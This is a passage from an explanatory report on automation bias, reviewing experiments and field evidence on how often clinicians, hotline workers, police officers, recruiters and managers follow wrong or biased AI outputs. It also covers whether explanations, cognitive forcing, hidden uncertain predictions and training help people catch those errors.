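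By this count the tool did slightly more harm than good, even though the participants' estimates were more accurate with it. Their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the limit. A more accurate estimate can still lead to the wrong decision. Suppose 22 per cent of the cells are tumour cells, and a pathologist first estimates 15 per cent, then moves to 26 after seeing the tool's estimate of 27. Her error has fallen from 7 points to 4, but her estimate is now above the cutoff, so she passes a sample that should have failed. The genetic test may then miss a mutation, and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

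The tool may not have caused all 38 switches. Pathologists' estimates vary a lot on this task, and some pathologists might have switched on a second attempt without any help. The study did not include a group that repeated the estimates without AI, so it is unclear how many would have.

The drift towards the tool is easier to see in the estimates themselves. Rosbach and colleagues fitted an equation to all 560:

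final estimate ≈ constant + 0.55 × own first estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate

When a pathologist's first estimates for two images were the same, her final estimate was about 4.4 points higher for the image with an AI estimate 10 points higher. This is anchoring, the pull of a number someone has just seen. It is not always a mistake, because if the tool's estimate is independent of hers and about as good, she should move roughly halfway towards it. People usually move only about 30 per cent of the way towards advice, but an earlier study cited by Rosbach and colleagues found that GPs assessing cancer risk moved 54 per cent of the way towards an AI estimate. The problem is that the pathologists also moved towards the bad estimates, though less than towards the good ones.

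Time pressure increased the weight participants gave the AI estimate from 0.41 to 0.48. There were 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without, though with such small numbers a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed. Errors after a harmful switch were larger under time pressure, averaging 28 points compared with 19 without it.

Participants relied on the tool less if they had more experience or had felt more confident in their unaided estimates. Those who felt confident while using the tool relied on it more. Average confidence also rose when the AI estimate was on the screen, so a clinician's confidence in an assisted answer may come partly from having seen the tool's estimate.

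### Nurses and drafts that nobody reads properly

These experiments asked people to make a judgement, mostly a diagnosis. With an AI scribe, the likely failure is simpler. A clinician signs a draft without reading it, or reads it too quickly to notice an examination that the scribe invented. Evidence about diagnosis may be a poor guide to how often this happens, because a doctor who distrusts the tool's medical opinions might still assume that it can take notes.

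*Generative AI in Health Sciences Education and Practice. Part 2* (Reimers, 2026), an overview for cardiac nurses, describes a field still at an early stage. Most of the research it covers is about whether the tools are feasible. In one early nursing study, ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 gave indecisive assessments of how serious cases were and recommended unnecessary tests. In another, neonatal nurses said that AI recommendations had prompted them to reflect on best practice. Neither study shows how often nurses follow wrong outputs, because the first tested the tool and the second gathered nurses' impressions.

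The trials of AI scribes in the same overview have focused on efficiency. They report that clinicians spend less time on administration, spend more time with patients and have a lighter mental load. These are real benefits, but time saved is an ambiguous measure of a tool that needs checking, because a clinician would save the most time by signing every draft unread.

Fox and colleagues and the Ontario evaluators counted mistakes in the drafts that AI scribes produced, but the number that reach the record also depends on how many the clinician misses. If 20 drafts in 100 each contained a serious error, clinicians who caught 90 per cent of the errors would leave 2 in the record, while clinicians who caught half would leave 10. An experiment could measure the share that clinicians miss by planting known errors in drafts and counting how many remain after the clinician signs. Healthwatch England's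 accounts of patients who found mistakes in their notes show that some errors remain, but not what proportion.

A related experiment suggests that AI drafts can influence clinicians even when they contain no obvious error. Reimers describes a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues in which doctors used a language model to help answer patients' messages. The assisted replies were longer and more thorough than replies doctors wrote from scratch, but they leaned significantly towards telling patients to manage the problem themselves and away from action such as arranging an appointment. A doctor could confirm that every sentence in such a reply was true and still send advice she would not have given without the draft.

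The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people do not always review AI-generated content effectively and consistently. Doing so is especially hard with AI scribe drafts, because a busy GP may have to review thirty a day and most will contain nothing harmful.

### Why there is no single rate

Averaging the results would not show how often clinicians follow wrong advice, because the percentages are shares of different things. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), another experiment, compared doctors' trust in AI outputs with whether the outputs were correct. For one of the models, 27 per cent of the outputs that doctors trusted appear to have been wrong, while 53 per cent of those they distrusted were right. The 27 per cent depends on the model as well as the doctors, because it would be zero if the model were always right, even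 if the doctors trusted every output.

| Study | Where the errors came from | What the result is measured over | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Planted in 12 of 40 mammograms | Readings with a wrong suggestion | 55% to 80% rated wrongly, depending on experience |
| Qazi and colleagues | Planted in 3 of 6 cases | All six cases, against error-free advice | Score 14 points lower |
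| Chanda and colleagues | The tool's own | Decisions where the doctor was first right and the tool wrong | 17 of 48 abandoned the right answer (35%) |
| Chanda and colleagues | The tool's own | All decisions | 17 of 736 (2%) |
| Rosbach and colleagues | The tool's own | All assisted assessments | 38 of 560 (7%) |
| *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* | The tool's own | Outputs that doctors trusted | 27% wrong |

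The two rows for Chanda and colleagues describe the same 17 mistakes, so a supplier or a critic could truthfully quote whichever figure suited them, 2 per cent or 35 per cent. The 35 per cent is more useful for judging how well doctors keep to a right answer when the AI gives a wrong one. The 2 per cent is closer to what a hospital needs to estimate how often the tool will do harm, provided that the tool errs about as often there as in the study.

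That condition usually fails when researchers plant the errors. Qazi's team planted errors in half of the recommendations it gave one group, and *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up with 72 doctors and a newer ChatGPT, used the same proportion. The lung pathology tool was wrong 2.3 per cent of the time. Suppose doctors would get every case right on their own but accept 35 per cent of a tool's wrong outputs. In 1,000 cases, they would make 175 mistakes with a tool that is wrong half the time and about 8 with one that is wrong 2.3 per cent of the time.

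Researchers have a good reason to plant so many errors. With a 2.3 per cent error rate, a doctor who read six cases would probably see none, and researchers would need thousands of readings to learn anything about how people handle them. But the error rate may also change how people behave. Doctors who notice one absurd recommendation in an hour will probably read the next more suspiciously, but they may stop looking for errors after a month without seeing any. Multiplying a laboratory rate by a tool's real error rate, as in the example above, could therefore understate the danger.

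Written cases differ from clinical work in other ways. No patient is harmed if a doctor in an experiment picks the wrong answer, so she may be less careful than she would be at work. Chanda and colleagues also told participants not to use textbooks or ask anyone for help, so the doctors could check CORA only against its own sources and what they already knew. But participants had CORA's answer and sources in front of them and had to rate every source before they could continue, which a busy clinic is unlikely to require.

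To get closer to a real appointment, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a tool that made suggestions while doctors were talking to a simulated patient. The study still found signs of over-reliance. According to the paper, most randomised evidence on language models for diagnosis comes from fixed written cases or structured tasks.

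### What happens with real patients

The clearest figures from practice come from an older tool, the software that prints a diagnosis on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease, cites a study of cases in which this software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of the cases, and in 10 per cent of them patients received unnecessary drugs to control their heart rhythm and prevent clots.

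The patients and the software's errors were real, and clinicians had every reason to be careful. The quarter probably includes some recordings that clinicians would have misread without any help, since the figures do not separate these from cases where the printed diagnosis misled them. Still, the result strongly suggests that automation bias also affects doctors treating real patients, not only those answering made-up questions on a website.

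Hospital records are harder to interpret for newer tools, such as the one whose lung-clot flags radiologists came to reject less often. Counting the errors that clinicians follow requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and hospitals mostly learn about the errors that somebody noticed. ECGs are unusual because the recording stays in the file, where a specialist can reread it years later.

A hospital could run the same kind of study on AI scribes by comparing a random sample of signed notes with the recordings. This would show how many false statements clinicians had missed. The hospital would have to do this before deleting the recordings.

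## Do managers and public officials defer to AI too?

Managers and public officials also follow wrong or biased AI advice, but how often seems to depend on what other information they have. Staff on a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, who had details of each call and could look up the family's records, overruled many faulty risk scores. In another study, people chose among job candidates whose CVs researchers had made equally good, and followed a biased AI tool's recommendations up to 90 per cent of the time.

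People can also defer selectively, giving advice more weight when it matches a stereotype than when it does not. This is called selective adherence. The West Midlands Police officers who accepted Copilot's material about Maccabi fans were already inclined to believe it, and they might have checked it more carefully if it had made the fans seem harmless.

### Predictions about teachers

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias and selective adherence in three Dutch experiments published in 2023. Participants made decisions about teachers' jobs after seeing a prediction of a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. If people trust computers too much, those who thought the prediction came from an algorithm should have followed it more often.

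Three experiments found no evidence of automation bias. The first had 605 participants, the second had 904, and the third had 1,345 civil servants.

The experiments suggest that participants gave the algorithm no special authority, but not that they checked its advice carefully, because the test compares an algorithm with a person. If 40 per cent of participants followed a bad prediction whether it came from an algorithm or a person, the test would find no automation bias.

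In the second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped minority. They did this whether the prediction came from a human expert or an algorithm, so the algorithm did not cause the prejudice. But its prediction could give a prejudiced manager a respectable reason for a decision she would hesitate to defend as a hunch.

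Selective adherence is easy to mistake for independent judgement. Suppose a tool gives low scores to 50 minority teachers and 50 others, and is equally accurate for both groups. A head teacher acts on 40 of the low scores for minority teachers and 25 of those for the others. She has overruled the tool 35 times, which would look like good evidence that she reviews its outputs properly. But her decisions are discriminatory unless something else in the files explains the difference.

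The civil servants in the third experiment did not show selective adherence, so it appeared in one of the two experiments in which it was tested. Shortly before the third experiment, a scandal broke in the Netherlands because the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they had no comparable group of civil servants from before the scandal. Officials may also differ from the public in other ways, or may have guessed what the experiment was about.

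Some evidence of deference comes from real decision-makers. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites research by Alex Albright on bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges receive a risk assessment of the defendant. Judges overruled assessments of low or moderate risk more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed the tool more often overall, and both patterns widened the racial gap in who went to jail. The judges may sometimes have had good reasons that the tool could not take into account, but their decisions still left plenty of room for inconsistency, which the tool was meant to reduce.

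### Police officers and their intuition

Advice can also match a person's professional experience instead of a stereotype. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested this in 2021 with 124 Dutch police officers in *Just like I thought*. Each officer read up to three short scenarios, about a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. The officers had to choose which of two locations to go to to help seal off the area, and a mock AI tool recommended one based on the offenders' likely escape route.

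The researchers had interviewed other officers to find out which location most would choose. These officers said, for example, that people who rob cash machines almost always escape in fast cars by motorway. A recommendation to wait near the motorway therefore matched police intuition, while one to wait on the road to a neighbouring town went against it. Some officers also saw a short explanation of the recommendation.

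On a scale from 1 to 7, the officers' average trust was about 5.3 when the recommendation matched police intuition and 4.9 when it did not. The explanations made no statistically significant difference. The odds that an officer followed a recommendation rose by about 28 per cent with each extra point of trust, although the plausible range ran from almost nothing to 62 per cent.

Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias, not automation bias, but their figures support a weaker claim. Even advice that went against police intuition scored well above the middle of the scale, so the officers hardly rejected it. A difference of 0.4 points in trust would by itself raise the odds of following the tool by only about 10 per cent. The analysis also left out a group that received no recommendation, so it does not show how many officers would have gone to the same place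 without the tool.

The experiment also had no right answer, because the escape was hypothetical. An officer who has seen ten robbers take the motorway has good reason to doubt a tool that sends her elsewhere. Her doubt is a bias only if she gives her experience more weight than it deserves, which this experiment could not measure.

The results suggest that officers will probably recognise from experience when a tool sends them somewhere absurd, but are much less likely to notice an error they would have made themselves. Suppose officers have long stopped too many people in one neighbourhood, and a tool trained on their records recommends more patrols there. The advice will sound right because it repeats their own past decisions, as Selten and colleagues recognise.

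Explanations may not solve this. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), a predictive-policing study with retired officers and lay people, explanations combining text and visuals increased the retired officers' trust but did not improve decisions.

### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

The best evidence from real public services comes from a computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. People there phone a hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect, and call workers decide whether to send someone to investigate. Since August 2016, the workers have had the help of a tool that uses public records to produce a risk score from 1 to 20.

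The tool labeled calls "mandatory" when the predicted risk of a child being taken into care scored 18 or more. Despite the label, a call worker could still decide against an investigation if her supervisor approved.

The county later discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so a child's history could be left out of the calculation. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were far too low and others too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the call workers had seen. They analyzed 11,802 calls from before and after the tool was introduced, excluding calls that the law required the county to investigate.

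| Calls | Share investigated |
| --- | --- |
| Deserved the mandatory label, before the tool existed | 58% |
| Deserved the label, after the tool's introduction | 71% |
| Displayed the label, rightly or wrongly | 66% |
| Displayed the label only because of the fault | 57% |

The call workers clearly used the tool. The county investigated about 45 per cent of calls both before and after it introduced the tool, but the later investigations focused more on families with high scores. The workers still declined a third of the calls that the tool labelled mandatory, and were more likely to decline when the label was wrong.

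The workers were even better at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. When a call deserved the mandatory label, workers were about equally likely to investigate it however low the displayed score was, even when the fault had taken more than 12 points off. In the mammography experiments, by contrast, many readers missed tumours that the software had wrongly passed as normal.

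A correct score is still only a prediction, so agreeing with it does not prove that a call worker was right. The investigators' findings are better evidence. Among families in the same 11 to 15 range, they opened a case for more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others they visited. The call workers seem to have picked out families who needed help.

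They did less well when the score was too high. They were not noticeably less likely to investigate these calls than others with the same displayed score, except in the highest range. And they still investigated 57 per cent of the calls that the fault had wrongly labelled mandatory. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, since the caller could have described something that no database contained. A needless visit also usually does less harm than leaving a child in danger, although it can frighten a family. But the rule about supervisors probably also contributed, because it made agreeing with the tool less work than overruling it.

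The results do not suggest selective adherence. Among calls that qualified for the mandatory label, the investigation rate rose for both Black and white children after the tool came into use, slightly more for white children. The rate was also similar in rich and poor neighbourhoods. These broad comparisons could miss bias in how workers handled particular kinds of call.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two likely reasons why these workers did better than many of the clinicians in experiments. The workers still had details of the call and access to the county's records, so they could read a child's history even when the tool had counted it as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Staff who join later might not develop the same skill, and we can't tell from the study whether they would do as well. Nor can we tell how much records, experience and the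 knowledge that a real child was at risk each contributed.

The call workers seem to have made up for the fault without knowing it existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have found it if the screen had shown the figures behind each score. Someone might also have found the zeros sooner if a worker had reported an oddly low score for a family with a long history.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

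The hotline's tool was visibly imperfect, which may have helped keep its users alert. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people make less effort when their AI tool is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs, and gave some recruiters AI recommendations of higher or lower quality. They had to judge the applicants' mathematical ability (Collins, 2024, *Human-AI collaboration*). The applicants' data came from an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua could compare the recruiters' judgements with real scores.

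According to Big Think's account of the experiment, recruiters with the better AI made worse judgements than those with the weaker AI. They spent less time on each CV, followed the recommendations blindly and did not improve with practice. The recruiters with the weaker AI were more critical and got better at working with it.

Dell'Acqua explains this with a model of effort. Checking takes effort, and the better the tool, the less often checking changes the answer. A recruiter may therefore stop checking because it no longer seems worth the effort, even if she has plenty of time. This differs from the usual account of automation bias, in which people miss errors because they are busy with something else. If Dell'Acqua is right, reducing a manager's workload may not make her check more.

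Employers may still do better with a stronger tool, even if recruiters defer to it. Suppose a weak tool judges 70 out of 100 applicants correctly. An alert recruiter corrects 14 of its 30 errors but wrongly changes 2 correct judgments, so she ends up with 82 right. Her colleague has a stronger tool and accepts everything it recommends. If that tool is right about 80 applicants, the colleague does slightly worse than the alert recruiter, but if it is right about 90, the colleague does better.

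### When every candidate is equally good

A recruitment shortlist can contain only qualified people and still be unfair. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when an AI tool prefers candidates of one race. This matters because employers often rely on people to check AI recommendations. Wilson told the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) that, in one survey, 80 per cent of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject anyone without human review.

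The experiment had 528 participants, who completed 1,526 shortlisting exercises for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each exercise, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates to interview. Two of the candidates were white men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all with similarly good work histories. The researchers included a fifth, unqualified candidate to disguise the purpose of the study.

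In some exercises, participants had no AI advice or advice that favoured neither group. In others, the tool was biased. Wilson and colleagues copied the milder bias from real language models. When the choice was between white and Black men, for example, the tool favoured the white men about 83 per cent of the time. They also reversed this bias, and tested an extreme version in which the tool recommended only people from one group.

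Participants chose the two groups equally often without AI advice or with unbiased advice. When the tool was biased, they favoured the same group as the tool in up to 90 per cent of exercises.

A participant who picks three of the four qualified men must give two places to one group and one to the other. The 90 per cent is how often the favoured group got the extra place, not its share of the interviews. Without a biased tool, each group gets the extra place about half the time, so every qualified man has a 75 per cent chance of an interview. At 90 per cent, the chance rises to 95 per cent for a man in the favoured group and falls to 55 per cent for a man in the other.

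The participants' choices closely followed the tool's whether its bias matched common American stereotypes about race and status or contradicted them, so this was not selective adherence. The most likely reason is that the candidates were so similar. Nothing in the CVs gave participants a reason to reject the tool's choice, so they could accept it without choosing anyone unsuitable. In the Dutch school experiments, other evidence contradicted the prediction, and participants had to decide which to believe.

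Previous hiring experience did not seem to protect participants, although Wilson and colleagues describe that analysis as exploratory. Participants' opinion of the tool affected how far they followed it, but some who thought its recommendations were poor or unimportant were still vulnerable to its bias in certain conditions.

Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates. This is a timed sorting task meant to reveal unconscious associations, in this case between race and status. Taking the test raised the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job by up to 13 per cent. That is useful but falls well short of solving the problem, and the experiment doesn't show how long the effect would last in an office.

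Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human in the loop are not enough. That seems right for this kind of bias. The hotline study shows that people can still correct other errors if they have their own evidence. To find a racial preference in its shortlists, an employer will have to count who gets interviews.

### Why managers learn slowly

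A radiologist who wrongly accepts an AI tool's flag may learn of the mistake from a biopsy a week later, but a manager who rejects a good candidate on an AI tool's advice never sees the work that person would have done. If the people she hired turn out well, she may conclude that the tool is excellent, even if it rejected several better candidates.

The hotline workers were in a similar position. They could learn what an investigator found if they sent one, but otherwise they would probably hear about the family again only if someone else called. Doctors often lack feedback too, especially about patients who never return, but medicine has more tests that can show whether a judgment was right.

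De-Arteaga and colleagues draw a related distinction between diagnosis and prediction. Much of the research on automation bias comes from aviation and medicine, where people could in principle find out whether the machine was right. Research on the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, mostly involves predictions about people, such as how well a student will do. Even a very good tool will often get such predictions wrong, and people who keep seeing it make mistakes may stop using it. Managers might therefore rely too little on a useful forecasting tool.

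Some public managers say they are wary of AI. *AI adoption in public administration*, an experiment on whether managers would introduce AI for internal management and whether their staff would accept it, found that scepticism prevailed. But it measured attitudes to adopting AI, not what people do once AI has given them a recommendation. Wilson and colleagues' study suggests that the two can differ.

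In 2025, José Parra-Moyano, Patrick Reinmoeller and Karl Schmedders reported in Harvard Business Review on an experiment in which more than 300 managers and executives predicted Nvidia's share price a month ahead, so their forecasts could soon be checked. Some then discussed their forecasts with colleagues while others consulted ChatGPT, and everyone could revise their answers. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and made worse forecasts than those who had talked to colleagues.

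The change in confidence is more informative than the difference in accuracy, which depended on a single outcome because everyone forecast Nvidia's share price for the same month. If the price had soared, the optimists would have been more accurate. The experiment also compared ChatGPT with a conversation between colleagues, who may simply be good at making each other cautious. Even so, an executive who becomes surer of a forecast without learning anything reliable about the future is more likely to make a bad decision based on it.

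The lack of correct answers also makes deference hard to measure. In the clinical experiments, researchers could count how often a doctor abandoned a right diagnosis. For shortlists and police deployments, they mostly have to measure trust, agreement with the tool or differences between groups. None of these gives a rate that we can compare with the one in Chanda and colleagues' study, where doctors abandoned 35 per cent of their right answers after wrong advice. The hotline comes closest, but researchers there used another prediction as the standard.

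### Managers in the health service

There is little evidence on whether health-service managers defer to AI. None of the experiments above tested them as a group, and a hospital manager's work differs from a recruiter's or a police officer's. A hospital manager might use AI to forecast winter admissions, plan staffing or draft a paper for the board.

In *Trust.ai?*, an interview-based article for the NHS managers' union, Ryan found that managers' and clinicians' views of generative AI ranged from general mistrust to great enthusiasm. Felix Peckitt, a data manager at the NHS body that plans services in west and north London, raised the familiar problem of plausible errors. Paul Jones, the chief digital officer at Leeds Teaching Hospitals, warned that doctors might not check AI scribes' notes. These are sensible concerns from people who know the systems, but the interviews do not measure how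 often managers themselves accept wrong outputs.

Suppose a manager asks a chatbot to summarise 300 complaints about a clinic. According to the summary, most are about waiting times. This matches what she already thought and supports the bid she is preparing for more staff. But the summary leaves out four complaints about a doctor who dismissed patients' chest pain, and she could discover the omission only by reading the complaints herself. The studies of police officers and recruiters give some reason to think she would not check, though neither tested anything quite like this.

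Managers also choose tools for other people, and they may rely too much on suppliers' claims when they do. NHS England has published a list of AI scribes, but Tom Micklewright, a GP and digital lead for the NHS in Cheshire and Merseyside, told Ryan that suppliers had certified themselves to get on it. A manager who took the list as proof of independent testing could choose a poor scribe for a whole hospital, leaving every doctor there to catch its errors.

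## What helps people notice a wrong output?

In a large test, explaining a tool's outputs made almost no difference to how well clinicians spotted the bad ones, although developers often suggest explanations for this purpose. People catch more errors when they have to think about a case before relying on the AI output, but they may also reject more right answers. The evidence for training, warnings and extra time is weaker than one might expect.

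### Explanations

The US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medical AI software, has asked developers to make a model's logic clear enough for clinicians to review, according to Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a University of Michigan article. Explanations could be especially useful for noticing bias, which a professional can rarely see in one case. If an explanation showed that a tool had based a pneumonia diagnosis on the patient's bones, a doctor could tell from a single X-ray that something was wrong.

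In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at Michigan published a randomised trial that tested almost exactly this question. They gave 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants nine written cases each of patients struggling to breathe. The clinicians had to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reports that the first two cases came without AI, the next six with a model's predictions, and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague. Of the clinicians, 226 saw explanations alongside the predictions and 231 did not.

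Some of the predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One such model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The explanation was a heatmap, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on. For a biased model, it highlighted something irrelevant, such as the low bone density common in old age.

| Model | Accuracy with the prediction alone | Accuracy with prediction and heatmap |
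| --- | --- | --- |
| None (baseline) | 73% | – |
| Standard | 76% | 77% |
| Deliberately biased | 62% | 64% |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points of accuracy that clinicians lost with the biased models, a difference that Healthcare Dive reports was not statistically significant. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the faults to be obvious and had expected clinicians to notice them. Clinicians always saw the cases without AI first, but tiredness is unlikely to explain the drop in accuracy, since accuracy rose when the later predictions came from the standard model.

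The researchers suggested several reasons for the failure. Nearly 67 per cent of the participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased. They may also have needed practice with heatmaps, and words might have worked better than pictures. A heatmap shows which parts of an X-ray affected the model's output, but not how. A doctor who sees a bright patch over the ribs has to work out for herself that the model is using her patient's age. To judge whether the patch is in the wrong place, she also has to read the X-ray properly, which is work she may have hoped the model would save her.

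Later research has not shown that heatmaps help people notice wrong outputs. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies, about 16 per cent, as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5 per cent of the time alone, 87.7 per cent with AI predictions, and 88.5 per cent when heatmap-style explanations were added to the predictions. The gain from adding explanations was not statistically significant. These averages cover all the scans, so they don't show whether the explanations helped on the few where the AI was wrong.

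Some studies that favour explanations have the same problem in a stronger form. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. An explanation that makes people follow good advice could make them follow bad advice too. However, in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, some people without medical training who were reading radiology reports moved from a wrong answer to the right one after seeing the explanation for an AI prediction that was also wrong. Reading a bad explanation seems to have made them reconsider their own reasoning.

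### When checking is cheaper than starting again

Explanations often fail to help people notice wrong outputs, and Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) give a good account of why in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. Checking many explanations takes about as much effort as doing the task, so people skip them and accept the output.

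A simple version of the argument is that checking is worth the effort when

*p* × *L* > *v*

where *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *L* is the loss from accepting a wrong one, and *v* is the cost of verifying it. Suppose a tool is wrong 1 time in 20, and its user would give up an hour to avoid one wrong answer. A check is then worth up to three minutes of her time. If the tool improves until it is wrong 1 time in 100, a check is worth only 36 seconds. An explanation helps if it brings the check within that limit.

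In five experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people followed wrong suggestions as often with an explanation as without one. In harder mazes, which took much more effort to solve alone, explanations made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions. Explanations also helped more when they were easier to understand. In another of the five experiments, people followed wrong suggestions less often when they earned more for correct answers.

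A maze is a favourable test because anyone can trace a route and be certain whether it leads to the exit. Few diagnoses can be checked with such certainty, but tools can still be judged by how easily users can check their output. If an AI scribe linked every sentence of its draft to the matching moment in the recording, a GP could check "no known allergies" in a few seconds. A cited guideline is less helpful because the GP can find the passage quickly but needs longer to decide whether it settles the question. The dermatology doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study often gave up right answers when a source only seemed to support a different one.

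### Thinking before seeing the answer

Cognitive forcing is meant to make people think, rather than to make the output easier to check. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025) describes it as a set of techniques for interrupting quick, intuitive judgement so that people consider evidence they might have overlooked. The best-known technique is to make users commit to an answer before seeing the AI output.

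In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three alternatives to showing people an AI's suggestion immediately. Their 199 participants, recruited online, looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.

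The table gives the share of questions on which people picked the right ingredient to remove. The last row is an estimate based on the other two.

| Questions | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, although people still did much better on those questions with no AI. The three versions of cognitive forcing worked about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer is better than waiting.

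Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that people caught more errors but also rejected more good suggestions. The loss of about 5 points on right suggestions could be partly chance, but Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret the experiment the same way. On these figures, forcing would improve overall accuracy only with a tool that was wrong more than about one time in five. If missing an error were ten times as bad as rejecting a right answer, forcing would be worthwhile with a tool that was wrong only 3 per cent of the time. It therefore seems better suited to cases where a missed error could do serious harm, such as a suspected cancer, than to routine letters.

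A 30-second wait on each of 100 scans would take 50 minutes out of a radiologist's day. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and those who liked and trusted a design most tended to do worst when the AI was wrong. A hospital that chose its software based on staff preference could easily pick the version that let the most errors through.

The benefit of answering first may not carry over to clinicians. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors who answered before seeing the AI output scored no higher than those who saw it first. In Chanda and colleagues' trial, all the doctors answered first, yet they still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when the tool was wrong. Neither trial compared the two orders only on cases where the output was wrong, so a benefit in those cases could have gone undetected. Writing down an answer first also leaves a record of what the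 clinician thought before the tool influenced her.

### Showing doubt, or showing nothing

A tool could also warn users when its output is uncertain. *To Trust or to Think* tested this by adding a line that gave the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever its output was uncertain. People did no better with this line than with the explanation alone. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment could see the AI's estimated probability for each condition, and they still became less accurate when its predictions were uncertain.

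A more drastic option is to hide doubtful outputs. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They asked 259 clinicians in nine US states to decide how to treat patients with the same kinds of breathing problem as in the 2023 trial. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and six with it. For three of those six, at least one of the model's three predictions was likely to mislead. One group saw every prediction, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of those likely to mislead.

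| Judgements where the AI was likely to mislead | No AI | Misleading prediction shown | Misleading prediction hidden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right decision about treatment | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Failed to treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions removed almost all of the increase in unnecessary treatment but none of the increase in missed treatment. Clinicians seem to have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. The other predictions may also have drawn their attention to the conditions still on the screen. Jabbour and colleagues point out that missed treatment may be the more dangerous mistake in these patients.

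The experiment's conditions also favored the idea, because the researchers knew the correct diagnoses and used them to hide every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones. A real tool can only estimate when it is wrong, so it would still show some wrong predictions made with high confidence. A hospital that buys a tool with this feature should therefore check whether its doctors miss more illness, as well as whether they follow fewer bad predictions.

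### Training and warnings

Doctors can know that AI makes mistakes without knowing which outputs are wrong. In a trial by Qazi and colleagues, doctors who had received 20 hours of AI training still did much worse when given faulty advice, though the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

Jabbour and colleagues compared clinicians who had used decision-support tools at work with those who had not. Misleading predictions lowered accuracy by 9 points in the experienced group and 12 in the other. When the tool hid those predictions, the experienced clinicians returned to their normal accuracy, while the others recovered only 3 points. Experience may explain these differences, but the experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be doctors. The researchers did not test the differences for statistical significance because the groups were too small.

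*Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) separates the effect of warnings from the effect of practice more clearly. In its experiment, 24 people ran a simulated industrial system with software that diagnosed faults. Some were only told that the software could fail, while others also saw it fail during training. Those who had seen it fail checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, but still not enough to rule out mistakes.

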